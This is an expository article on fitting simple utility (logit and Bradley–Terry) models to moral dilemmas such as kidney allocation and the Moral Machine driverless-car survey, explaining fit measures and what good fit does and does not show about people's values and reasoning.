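# What good fit of simple utility models to moral choices does and does not reveal

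## Utility models of choice and how their fit is measured

A utility model of choice is a formula that gives each option in a decision a number, its utility, and predicts that people will usually pick the option with the highest number. Economists developed such models to forecast how people travel and shop. More recently, researchers have fitted them to moral dilemmas, such as who should get a scarce organ or whom a driverless car should spare. Many of these models have only a few adjustable numbers, and they often predict new answers well. Good predictions may support reading these numbers as a record of what people value, depending on what the numbers are and how researchers arrive at them.

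### From a dilemma to a formula

One kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A is 30, had five alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, and has no other major health problem. Patient B is 70, had one drink a month, and is otherwise just as healthy. Who should get the kidney?

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, put questions like this to 289 people online. Each patient had three attributes, each with two possible values: age (30 or 70), drinking (rare or frequent) and other illness (none or skin cancer in remission). That makes eight possible patients and 28 possible pairs. Everyone answered all 28, giving 8,092 choices.

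To turn a question into data, a researcher writes each patient as a list of three numbers, with 1 for the value that most people would expect to favour the patient (young, light drinker, no cancer) and 0 for the other. Patient A becomes (1, 0, 1) and patient B becomes (0, 1, 1). The full record is these two lists and the person's answer. It omits how long the person hesitated, what reasons they had, and what they imagined about the two patients.

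The simplest utility is a weighted sum of the attributes:

V = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃

Here x is the patient's list of attributes and w is a list of weights, one per attribute. A large weight on age means that being 30 rather than 70 adds a lot to a patient's utility.

People give different answers to the same moral question. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI answers to 14 pairs of kidney patients, and 17.31% of the human answers went against the majority. A model based only on the listed attributes would predict that everyone answers alike, so modellers add a random term ε to each option's utility V and assume that the person picks the option with the higher total, U = V + ε. This is a random utility model. The random term covers everything that the listed attributes leave out, including differences between people, passing moods,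 slips, and facts that the researcher never recorded. Hess, Daly and Batley (2018), in *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation*, point out that researchers often cannot tell from the data how much of the randomness comes from the chooser and how much from the analyst's ignorance.

To get probabilities out of the model, one has to say how the random terms behave. The usual assumption is that they are independent draws from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. Write a for exp(V(A)) and b for exp(V(B)). With Gumbel noise of unit spread, the probability that A's total utility falls below a level x is exp(−a·e^(−x)), and the same holds for B with b in place of a. Patient A wins whenever A's total lands at some level x and B's total lies below it. Summing over every level means integrating a·e^(−x)·exp(−(a + b)·e^(−x)) over all x. The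 substitution t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of a·exp(−(a + b)t) from zero to infinity, which equals a/(a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a gives

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(A) − V(B))))

This is the logit model. As A's advantage in utility grows, the probability of choosing A rises along an S-shaped curve from near 0, through one half when the utilities are equal, to near 1. For pairs, statisticians call the same formula the Bradley–Terry model and often write it as a/(a + b), where a and b are the items' scores. The log-odds of choosing A over B, log(a/b), equal V(A) − V(B).

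The Gumbel assumption is partly a convenience. Normally distributed noise leads to a different formula, but the two models usually give very similar results in practice, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023).

In this example, Freedman and colleagues' fit implies weights of about 2.42 for being 30, 2.03 for rare drinking and 1.23 for having no cancer. (Their published table seems to list the underlying scores against the wrong patients. The scores multiply out correctly only in order of profile number, so these weights use that order.) Patient A's utility is 2.42 + 1.23 = 3.65, and Patient B's is 2.03 + 1.23 = 3.26. The difference is 0.39, and exp(−0.39) is about 0.68. The model therefore predicts that 1/(1 + 0.68), or about 60%, of people will give the kidney to Patient A, the young heavy drinker. Neither patient has cancer,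 so that weight adds the same amount to both utilities and doesn't affect the prediction.

### Few numbers, many predictions

A model is low-dimensional when a small set of free numbers generates all its predictions. Eight patients form 28 pairs, so a table that gave each pair its own probability would need 28 numbers. In general, n items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, and the Bradley–Terry model produces them all from n−1 free scores (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). For eight patients, the Bradley–Terry model therefore needs seven numbers, and the weighted sum needs three.

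Freedman and colleagues fitted both the seven-score and the three-weight version. For the pair above, the two versions give almost the same probability, about 0.60. When the healthy young light drinker is paired with the same patient with cancer in remission, the separate scores give the healthy patient a probability of 0.81, and the three weights give 0.77.

A model that gives each option a single score cannot represent every pattern of choices. Suppose most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that cycle, because scores put all the options in a single order. A good fit therefore means that the choices roughly followed one scale.

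The standard way to find the weights is maximum likelihood. For any set of weights, the model gives a probability to each answer that people actually gave, and the product of those probabilities is the likelihood. A computer adjusts the weights until no further change increases the likelihood. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with three imaginary patients and 100 respondents per pair, of whom 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The predictions are close but inexact because two free numbers must fit three frequencies.

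### Where the model came from

The basic idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that two things each produce a noisy sensation and the person reports whichever feels stronger. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo worked out the a/(a + b) formula for rating chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered the formula in 1952, and it is named after them. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on what other options are available.

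The economist Daniel McFadden made random utility a practical forecasting tool, drawing on the work of Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak. By the early 1970s he was predicting travel choices from attributes such as cost and waiting time. The method spread through transport planning, marketing, health economics and political science.

Choice modellers were late to study moral decisions. Chorus (2015), in *Models of moral decision making*, reviewed research on moral choice in psychology and economics and found that choice modellers rarely considered the moral side of decisions explicitly. Chorus, Liebe and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Models of moral decision making*, listed applications to refugee housing, the rationing of health care, charity and animal welfare. One reason they gave for the delay is that economists had designed the models for consumers who want the best option within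 a budget, and a person who asks which option is right may be doing something else. *Identifying moral antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models*, a doctoral thesis, adds two difficulties: people may change their minds while they think about a dilemma, and they may hide their preferences to avoid judgment.

AI developers use the same formula to train chatbots. People compare two replies to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, which scores replies. They then train the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores. The probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), where the score r comes from a neural network that reads the prompt and the reply, instead of from a weighted sum. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the result "a binary logit model". The fitting method is also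 the same, because training minimises the negative log-likelihood of the recorded comparisons, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains.

### Measuring fit

Held-out accuracy is the simplest measure. The researcher sets some choices aside, fits the weights to the rest, and counts how often people picked the option the model rated more probable.

The accuracy of a model that uses only the patients' attributes has a ceiling, which depends on how much people disagree. Without information about the respondent, the model can do no better than predict the majority answer every time. On the 14 pairs in Dickerson and colleagues' data, that prediction would be right 82.69% of the time, so no formula built from the patients' attributes could correctly predict the remaining 17% of answers as well.

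Accuracy also ignores how confident the predictions are. Log-likelihood accounts for this by summing, over all choices, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero are better. If the model gave an answer a probability of 0.01 and the person chose it, that choice lowers the log-likelihood sharply.

Suppose ten new people face the kidney question above, and six choose patient A:

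| Model | Probability of A | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted weights | 0.60 | 60% | −6.7 |
| Every weight multiplied by 5.6 | 0.90 | 60% | −9.8 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 50% on average | −6.9 |

The first two models favour the same patient in every pair, so their accuracy is the same on any data set. But in this pair, one model predicts that 40% of people will choose the less favoured patient, and the other predicts 10%. The model that predicts 10% is overconfident, and its log-likelihood is lower than that of a model that gives each option a 50% probability. The two models differ only in scale, the overall size of the weights relative to the random term. Scale also causes problems when researchers compare people.

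AUC, short for "area under the curve", is also unaffected by the scale of the weights. It compares a random question where the person chose the first-listed patient with a random question where the person chose the second. AUC is the probability that the model gave the first-listed patient a higher chance of being chosen in the former question than in the latter, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, multiplying every weight by 5.6 does not change it.

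Extra free parameters always let a model fit the data used to estimate them a little more closely, so researchers also need a way to compare models of different sizes. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) penalises each added parameter. It equals twice the number of free parameters minus twice the log-likelihood at the best fit, and lower is better. By this rule, the seven-score kidney model beats the three-weight one only if its log-likelihood is more than 4 points higher. Over 8,092 choices, that is a very small average improvement per choice, so AIC will favour the larger model even when its predictions are hardly better.

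McFadden proposed a measure that resembles the R² of linear regression. SAS's *Model Fit and Goodness-of-Fit Statistics* defines it as 1 − ln L/ln L₀, where L is the model's likelihood and L₀ is that of a model without any attributes. For the ten people in the table, the fitted weights give 1 − 6.73/6.93, or about 0.03. This value is low, even though the model's predicted 60% matches the observed share exactly, because the ten people split almost evenly. A model of a more lopsided choice could score far higher without being any closer to the truth.

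### Three claims about a model that fits

If a model does well on all of these measures, a researcher might claim that it predicts choices (the predictive claim), that it describes how people make them (the process claim), or that it represents what the chooser values (the value claim). These claims need different evidence, but the word "utility" makes them easy to confuse.

Evidence that a model predicts well comes from new choices of the kind one wants to forecast. McFadden's best-known test used such choices. Before San Francisco's BART rail system opened, the official forecast was that it would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed travellers, fitted a model to their choices and forecast 6.3%. In 1975 the true share was 6.2%. McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team had been, to some extent, "right for the wrong reasons", because it had overestimated both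 how willing people were to walk to a station and how many would keep taking the bus. The forecast of BART's total share was still accurate, but a planner who used the same model to decide how many parking spaces a station needed would have got a poor answer.

The kidney survey has a similar limit. All 28 pairs are in the data, so a researcher who holds out a random tenth of the answers tests the model on pairs that also appear in its training data. A high score supports predictions about choices among those eight patients, but not about choices involving a patient aged 50 or one with small children.

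The claim that a model describes the process of choice needs more evidence than good fit. Hess and colleagues separate this process, which nobody observes, from the outcome, which the researcher observes, and they note that a model can predict the outcome accurately without representing the process. On their reading, people behave "as if" they maximised a random utility, and many different mental procedures could produce that behaviour. Very different processes can also lead to the same formula. Hamilton and colleagues collect about two dozen derivations of the Bradley–Terry formula, including ones based on noisy sensations, sudden-death play-offs and the game of conkers. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two accounts of why choices vary produce identical choice probabilities when their noise is set to matching levels. In one, hidden shocks push a person's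 utilities up and down, while in the other, the utilities stay fixed and the person gains something from keeping the choice random. Recorded choices therefore cannot show which account is correct.

Evidence about how people reach their choices has to come from something other than model fit. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) reports interviews in which participants talked through their choices between kidney patients. Such interviews provide evidence about participants' reasoning, although people can be wrong about their own reasoning.

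The value claim matters most when somebody wants to act on the weights. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* describes a project that fitted a plain logit model to survey choices to build a baseline "ethical goal function" for automated vehicles. Building that function treats the weights as a measure of what society wants from the cars, and goodness of fit alone does not justify doing so.

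Freedman and colleagues were more careful with their own scores. Their top patient scored 1 and the runner-up 0.236. They explained that this gap means respondents very rarely passed over the first patient, not that saving the first is more than four times as important as saving the second. They then reran their kidney-matching simulation with scores that kept the same order but ranged only from 1 to 0.993. The matches hardly changed, because the algorithm used the scores only to break ties between equally large sets of transplants, and for that purpose the order was nearly all that mattered.

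They also had evidence about values that did not come from choices between patients. Before the main survey, they asked 100 other people which attributes a kidney policy morally ought and ought not to take into account. Eighty said age should count and ten said it should not, although the instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably inflated the first figure. Such answers are more direct evidence of values than a weight is, because the choices would produce a weight on age whether or not the people who made them thought age should matter.

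## What simple utility models achieve on the Moral Machine data

The kidney survey collected 8,092 choices, and the Moral Machine, a website about driverless cars, collected almost 5,000 times as many. Visitors see a car whose brakes have failed. It can stay in its lane or swerve, and either option kills somebody. Visitors click the outcome they find more acceptable.

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used 13 dilemmas per session. Each side of a dilemma has up to five potential victims, drawn from 20 character types that include a man, a girl, a baby in a stroller, an elderly woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. The software draws two dilemmas from each of six contrasts: humans against pets, young against old, female against male, fit against large, high against low social status, and more lives against fewer. The remaining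 dilemma has a random mix of characters. The software also varies which group the car will hit if it stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether pedestrians are crossing on green, on red or without a signal. With these variations, the six contrasts allow about 26 million different dilemmas.

In their own analysis of 39.61 million decisions, Awad and colleagues measured how much each attribute changed a character's chance of survival, averaged over everything else in the dilemma. They didn't fit utilities. The young had an advantage of 49 percentage points over the old, so in a straight choice between the two, about three answers in four spared the young. That average can't predict what people will do when the young person is crossing on red and the old person on green. Predicting that choice requires combining the attributes, most simply in a weighted sum.

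Visitors to the Moral Machine site chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of any country. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that much of people's apparent wish to treat lives unequally comes from forcing them to choose between two deaths.

### Eighteen weights from eight answers

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, wanted a machine to learn a person's moral outlook from a few answers. They reduced the characters and circumstances to 18 features, such as young, old, female, doctor, criminal, passenger and crossing illegally. A female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor". Each side's utility is a weighted sum of its feature counts, and the logit model converts the difference between the two utilities into a probability of swerving.

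Eight answers from one person can't determine 18 weights, because many very different sets of weights would explain the same answers about equally well. Kim and colleagues therefore assumed that each person's weights are drawn from a normal distribution for their group, with a mean for every feature and a covariance for every pair of features. If people who put a high weight on babies also tend to put a high weight on pregnant women, one answer about a baby shifts the estimates of both weights. When a person's answers give little information about a weight, its estimate stays close to the group's mean. This is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimates the group's distribution and the individual weights together.

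To test it, Kim and colleagues selected 10,000 respondents and kept each one's first 13 answers. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the model to the first eight answers from each person and predicted the other five. They compared it with three simpler versions:

- one set of character weights that everybody shares;
- one set of feature weights that everybody shares;
- separate feature weights for each person, with no group to borrow from.

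Shared feature weights predicted better than shared character weights, and the full model predicted better than both. The full model also improved as the sample grew, but the version without a group did not, because one person's answers had no effect on its estimates for anyone else.

These results support the claim that the model can predict how the same people will answer more questions of the same kind. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that they had fitted and tested the model on a single source of data, and proposed trying it on other kinds of dilemma. But they also made a claim about process, writing that the model "well-describes how the human mind processes moral dilemmas".

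Kim and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with response times. They took 22,451 judgments from 1,727 American respondents, dropped any that took longer than two minutes, and inferred each person's weights. For every dilemma, they calculated how far the predicted probability of swerving was from one half. People answered faster when it was further away. Kim and colleagues took this as support for the model as a description of how people resolve dilemmas, since a choice between nearly equal utilities should be harder.

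The finding adds something new, because the model had not used response times. But it doesn't favour a weighted sum over other ways of reaching a decision, since any model that gives roughly correct choice probabilities will identify the same dilemmas as close calls, however it computes them. For example, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on more than ten million human choices from other psychological experiments. Centaur's uncertainty about people's responses tracked their response times better than the uncertainty of purpose-built cognitive models did, but this doesn't show that the participants made their choices the way a language model computes its predictions.

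The abstract of the published version comes closer to a claim about people's values when Kim and colleagues write that the model "rapidly and accurately infers people's preferences". With real respondents, however, researchers can only check how accurately the model predicts answers, because nobody knows the true weights.

In a simulation, the researcher knows each respondent's true weights. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, simulated thousands of respondents, each with their own weights, and generated their answers with Kim and colleagues' decision rule. They then compared a hierarchical Bayesian model, which estimated each person's weights, with a neural network that predicted answers directly from the dilemma. Although the Bayesian model was given the exact mean and covariance of the group's weights, the network predicted better when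 those weights were not normally distributed. Giving the network eight of a person's answers did not significantly change its performance, so it was predicting from the group's general pattern. A model that did not use individual weights could therefore outpredict one that estimated them, even though every respondent had such weights.

Because the normal distribution is the modeller's choice, Sivill (2019) considers alternatives to it in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*. In Wiedeman and colleagues' simulation, even a forecaster who knew everyone's weights exactly would get some answers wrong, because the simulated people's choices included a random draw.

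### Fifteen million decisions

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, worked on a far larger scale and ignored differences between respondents. They used the 15,226,477 decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. One model had only two penalties, one for a side the car must swerve to save and one for a side whose pedestrians are crossing illegally. Another gave each of the 20 character types a utility and summed them for each side. A third combined the penalties with the utilities. They also trained a neural network on the same description of each dilemma, without requiring it to treat, for instance, a girl on the left the same as a girl on the right.

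| Model | Free numbers | Held-out accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules only | 2 | 0.630 | 0.631 |
| Character utilities only | 20 | 0.719 | 0.779 |
| Rules and character utilities | 22 | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| The same, plus the six contrasts | 28 | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| Final interpretable model | 211 | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | over 3,000 | 0.768 | 0.833 |
| Table lookup | one per dilemma | 0.804 (not held out) | 0.890 (not held out) |

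Agrawal and colleagues split the data by dilemma, so the models had to predict choices for combinations of characters and signals that were not in the training data. This was a harder test than holding out a random tenth of the kidney answers. A coin toss would score 0.500, and the 22-number model achieved more than 95% of the network's improvement over that score.

The table lookup predicts the majority answer to each dilemma. As with the kidney pairs, no model given only the dilemma can predict the same answers more accurately, so Agrawal and colleagues use the lookup's accuracy as an upper bound.

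This bound is too high, though, because the lookup is built from the same answers it predicts. Suppose that people in general split evenly on a dilemma and only two of them have answered it. Those two agree half the time, which gives the lookup a score of 100%, and disagree half the time, which gives it 50%. It therefore averages 75%, when nobody could predict a new person's answer better than half the time. The true ceiling for new answers must be somewhat below 0.804, so the best models are closer to it than the table suggests.

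In an earlier version of the work, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) found that the network predicted better than the simple models only when the data set exceeded about 100,000 decisions. With as many answers as a large laboratory study collects, the simple models predicted better. A psychologist with a few thousand answers could therefore find that a weighted sum predicts better than a more flexible model and take that as evidence for the weighted sum, when the flexible model may just have lacked the data to learn the exceptions.

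With millions of answers, AIC's penalty for extra parameters matters even less than it did in the kidney survey. The network has about 3,000 more parameters than the 22-number model but still scored better on Agrawal and colleagues' normalized AIC (0.999 against 1.052, where lower is better).

### Why they compared the simple model with the network

The usual way to improve a model is to look for its largest errors and ask what it has missed. In a data set this size, the largest errors can be misleading. Write f for the true share of people who would choose an option, g for the simple model's prediction, and y for the share in the data, which is f plus noise with variance σ². The average squared gap between the data and the model is then

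E(y − g)² = E(f − g)² + σ²

Only the part that depends on f − g reflects a fault in the model. The more dilemmas a researcher searches, the more extreme the largest noise term will be, so noise fills the top of the list.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the simple model with the network's prediction, f̂. This gap also contains error, because f̂ is not exactly f, but a network can smooth out the oddities of one dilemma by learning from thousands of similar ones. Once the network adds less than σ² to the gap, its disagreements with the simple model are a better guide to that model's real faults than the data are. Nobody can observe f, so as a rule of thumb the team trusted the network once it predicted better than the simple model. They called the procedure scientific regret minimization because it focuses on errors the modeller could have avoided.

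The largest disagreement with the raw data shows why this was sensible. A car is heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats in the other lane. According to the data, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill the four people. The simple model predicted 11.5%, and the network predicted 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 very similar dilemmas, in which between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants killed the humans.

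They describe the odd result as noise, but it can't be ordinary sampling noise. If the true share were near the network's figure, 649 independent visitors would almost always produce a share between 12% and 21%. A recording fault, or one visitor giving the same answer hundreds of times, seems more likely. The supplementary tables contain similar cases. In one dilemma, none of the 1,124 answers was to kill the group on the left, though the network predicted 44%. A researcher who trusted the raw data would have looked for a moral principle to explain these answers.

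The method has a blind spot. If the network and the simple model make the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

### A large error behind a good average

In one dilemma, with 2,541 answers, a human is crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal is crossing legally in the other lane. The 22-number model, which has an accuracy of 0.756, predicted that 69.9% of people would let the car kill the human. In fact 30.1% did, and the network predicted 27.2%.

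The model's weights explain the mistake. Saving the human meant swerving, so the human's side carried the penalties for both swerving and crossing illegally. Together, these penalties outweighed the model's extra utility for a human over an animal. The model gave the human's side a utility 0.84 below the animal's, while the answers implied a utility 0.84 above it.

In a starker example from the earlier version of the study, a baby in a stroller was crossing illegally in front of the car and a cat was crossing legally. People saved the baby in 82.6% of answers, but a model of the same form predicted 42.5%. A weighted sum applies the same penalty for illegal crossing whether the other potential victim is a doctor or a cat, and the penalty that best fit millions of answers overall was far too large when the other potential victim was a cat.

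This error hardly affects the overall score. Reversing the model's prediction in the 2,541-answer dilemma would correctly predict about 1,000 more of the 15.2 million answers, a gain of less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

Agrawal and colleagues corrected the model by adding a term that applies only when humans face animals and favours the humans whatever the signal or the car's lane. A second group of errors involved age. In a dilemma between old and young pedestrians with 11,554 answers, the model predicted that 63.6% of people would kill the group on the left, but only 34.3% did. Humans against animals and old against young were two of the six contrasts the Moral Machine's designers had used, so the team added terms for all six. Accuracy rose from 0.756 to 0.760. In later rounds they added special terms for pregnant women, doctors and criminals, and let the effects of the crossing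 signal and the car's lane vary from one contrast to another. Accuracy reached 0.768, the same as the network's.

The total gain in accuracy was 1.2 percentage points. A researcher who looked only at accuracy could reasonably have stopped at a model with 22 parameters, even though it predicted that most people would run over a baby to save a cat.

A more automatic search did not find the same improvements. Agrawal and colleagues also started from all 1,562 two-way and three-way combinations of the original features and repeatedly discarded those that made no clear difference. The result scored 0.758, below their own model after its first revision. Combinations of two or three features don't capture contrasts that depend on all the characters at once, such as everyone on one side being human and everyone on the other being an animal. The team found the contrasts by reading through the failures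 and recognising what they shared. *Automated scientific minimization of regret* (2025) describes a way to automate this procedure, because highly predictive models by themselves "offer limited insight into the underlying cognitive mechanisms".

The new terms also change what the weights mean. A man's utility in the original model was the same whoever stood in the other lane, but part of what favours him in the final model depends on who the alternative is. Agrawal and colleagues' published table gives a man a weight of 0.339, a dog 0.333, an old man 0.271 and a homeless person 0.208. The model doesn't predict that people will save the dog over a human, because a separate humans-versus-animals term of 1.034 favours the human. The weights alone therefore don't show that people care about a dog as much as a man, or more than a homeless person. The automatic search, with an accuracy only one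 point lower, gave the man 0.692 and the dog 0.152.

The weight of 1.034 is almost exactly the difference between two other weights in the table, 0.828 for humans in the car's path and −0.207 for animals in the car's path, which is 1.035. The same relation holds, within rounding, for every other contrast in the table. This suggests that each contrast term duplicates a combination of two others. If so, weight could be moved between the three terms without changing any prediction, and the published values depend partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights the software returned.

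### Three experiments with new participants

A search through millions of answers will turn up some patterns by chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore registered predictions about three patterns in advance and tested them on workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They recruited 2,086 people, planning to have 1,956 left after excluding those who failed attention checks. Each participant answered 28 dilemmas, 14 of which tested the predictions.

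The final model needed a separate term for criminals because people did not give them the usual priority of humans over animals. In the experiment, participants chose between saving a dog and saving a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal less often than the other men in all 18 comparisons, by 9 to 24 percentage points, and every difference was statistically significant. For example, when the human was crossing legally in the car's path, 65% saved the criminal and 89% saved the ordinary man.

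Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as dehumanization: participants did not apply the "human" feature to criminals. The experiment alone can't establish that, because people who simply gave criminals a low utility would also save them less often when the alternative was saving dogs. The argument that more than low utility is involved rests on the model, which already included a low weight for criminals and still needed the extra term.

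**Children who cross illegally.** In a weighted sum, an adult added to both sides cancels out, but in the Moral Machine data the extra adult changed people's choices when the child's side was crossing illegally. People spared a lone boy in the car's path over an old man in 64% of answers, but when each side also had an adult, they spared the boy's side in only 52%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the rules but blame an adult who does so.

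They predicted significant differences in four comparisons and none in eight others. Three of the four and seven of the eight came out as predicted. But the published results table shows the opposite of the effect described in the text. For illegal crossing, it gives 71% for the boy's side with an adult and 64% without. The column headings may be swapped. If they are correct, the experiment contradicts the original finding.

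The sizes of the differences also raise doubts about the explanation. The differences with illegal crossing were 5 to 8 points, compared with about 12 in the Moral Machine data. One of the comparisons that should have shown no effect, in which a boy crossed legally, had a difference of 6 points. None of the planned tests directly measured whether the difference was larger when the child crossed illegally, as the explanation requires.

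When there was no crossing signal, people treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path about halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. They treated a man or a large person in the same position almost like someone crossing illegally. All eight predictions held in the experiment. When the car was heading for an adult man, 14% of participants saved him if there was no signal, compared with an average of 25% across the legal and illegal versions. For a woman, the figures were 55% and 50%, close enough to count as no difference. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that this is motivated reasoning, in which people assume that the person they would rather not save was breaking the law. The experiment did not measure what participants assumed.

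So the model led researchers to at least two effects that new participants also showed, and an additive model would have missed the one about crossing signals. The experiments give less support for exact forecasts. Across the six versions of the criminal dilemma, 37% to 56% of Moral Machine answers saved the criminal over the dog, compared with 63% to 78% on Mechanical Turk. In three versions, most Moral Machine visitors saved the dog, while most Mechanical Turk participants saved the criminal. A model that reproduced the Moral Machine answers perfectly would have predicted the wrong majority choice in those three versions, though it would have been right that criminals are saved less often than other people.

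Careless clicking on the website can't explain the reversal. Random answers would pull the share who saved the criminal towards 50%, but not past it. When a criminal crossing illegally was in the car's path, 63% of the paid participants saved the criminal, compared with 37% of the website's visitors. Either the two groups differed, or the setting changed how they answered.

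## Different decision rules that fit the same moral choices

A weighted sum predicted about three quarters of the Moral Machine answers. But people can also choose by counting the reasons on each side, going by the reason that matters most to them, or ignoring differences that seem small. On most dilemmas these procedures pick the same option as a weighted sum, so good fit is weak evidence that people compute one.

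### Three rules and 27 patterns

Suppose a kidney decision depends on three attributes: the years of life that the transplant would add, the number of dependents, and time on the waiting list. Each attribute favours patient A, favours patient B or is tied, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 patterns. Three people decide in different ways:

- The weigher gives 3 points to the patient with more years to gain, 2 to the one with more dependents and 2 to the one who has waited longer, and picks the higher total.
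- The counter picks the patient whom more attributes favour.
- The ranker picks the patient with more years to gain, looks at dependents only if the years are tied, and looks at waiting time only if both are tied.

All three agree on 19 patterns. They disagree on the four below and on the same four with A and B swapped.

| Years / dependents / waiting | Weigher | Counter | Ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
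| A / B / B | B | B | A |
| A / B / tied | A | tie | A |
| A / tied / B | A | tie | A |
| tied / A / B | tie | tie | A |

The weigher therefore agrees with the counter on 23 of the 27 patterns, and with the ranker on the same number. The weigher and the counter never pick opposite patients. The weigher and the ranker do so in only two patterns, where the years favour one patient and both other attributes favour the other. They differ morally in these two patterns because the ranker thinks that nothing can outweigh extra years of life, while the weigher thinks that enough other considerations can. A hospital choosing between these views would learn most from these two patterns, which are also the easiest to leave out of a survey.

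In Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey, age had the largest weight, and only one of the 28 pairs set age against both other attributes. That pair was a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission and a 70-year-old light drinker without cancer. A model that got every answer to that pair wrong would lose less than four percentage points of accuracy.

A researcher who estimates the weights can do better than 23 out of 27. Weights of 1, 1 and 1 reproduce the counter's choices exactly, and weights of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce the ranker's, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. So a weighted sum can perfectly fit the choices of someone who does not weigh the attributes against each other. If the fitted weight on one attribute is very large, the person may care about it a great deal, or may consider the other attributes only when the options tie on that one.

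### Why crude weights predict well

Psychologists faced this problem when they modelled expert judgment. In 1960 Paul Hoffman called a linear model of an expert's judgment "paramorphic", meaning that a weighted sum could reproduce the expert's conclusions even if the expert computed no such sum.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows that the exact weights in a linear model matter little. In one of the studies it describes, 80 graduate students predicted other students' first-year grades from ten pieces of information, such as test scores and peer ratings. The predictions of these judges had an average correlation of 0.33 with the true grades. Linear models fitted to each judge's predictions did better, at 0.50. The models seemed to have extracted the judges' real policy and removed their inconsistency.

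Dawes and Bernard Corrigan tested that explanation with random weights. They put all the variables on the same scale, used common sense to choose the direction of each effect, and drew the size of each weight at random. The predictions of ten thousand such models had an average correlation of 0.51 with the grades, so the weights taken from the judges were no better than random ones. Predictions made with equal weights had a correlation of 0.60.

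Different decision rules can fit the same moral choices because of what Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards called a "flat maximum". Near the best weights, large changes in the weights hardly change the output. Suppose one person scores options by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y, where X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread. They disagree about which attribute matters more, but their scores correlate at 0.80.

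A sum can closely fit even a rule in which no dimension has a separate effect. In a 1961 experiment, Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson gave ellipses a value based on size, eccentricity and greyness. The value was ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are the values on those three dimensions, so the effect of each dimension depended on the other two. An equally weighted sum still had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values, because raising any dimension raised the true value.

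Dawes's studies were about predicting outcomes such as grades, and moral dilemmas differ from them in one important way. The flat maximum depends on attributes that don't pull against each other. If X and Y have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the two people's scores is

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ)

Suppose one rule weights two attributes 2 to 1 and another weights them 1 to 2. If the attributes have equal variance and correlation ρ, the correlation between the two rules' scores is 0.80 when ρ is zero, 0.50 when ρ is −0.5, and zero when ρ is −0.8. Survey designers write dilemmas so that attributes conflict, which makes ρ negative, so a well-designed survey can distinguish between weights that would be interchangeable in everyday cases. In a survey with many easy pairs, fit will change less as the weights move away from their best values, and accuracy will probably be higher too.

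### Completeness and restrictiveness

Suppose the 27 patterns are equally common and everybody tosses a coin to break ties. A model with the weigher's weights would then predict 87% of the counter's answers and 87% of the ranker's. No model could predict the counter's answers better, because the counter tosses a coin in seven patterns. The ranker tosses a coin only when all three attributes are tied, so a perfect model would predict 98% of the ranker's answers.

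Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure that takes this ceiling into account. Completeness is the share of the possible improvement over a naive baseline that a model achieves:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

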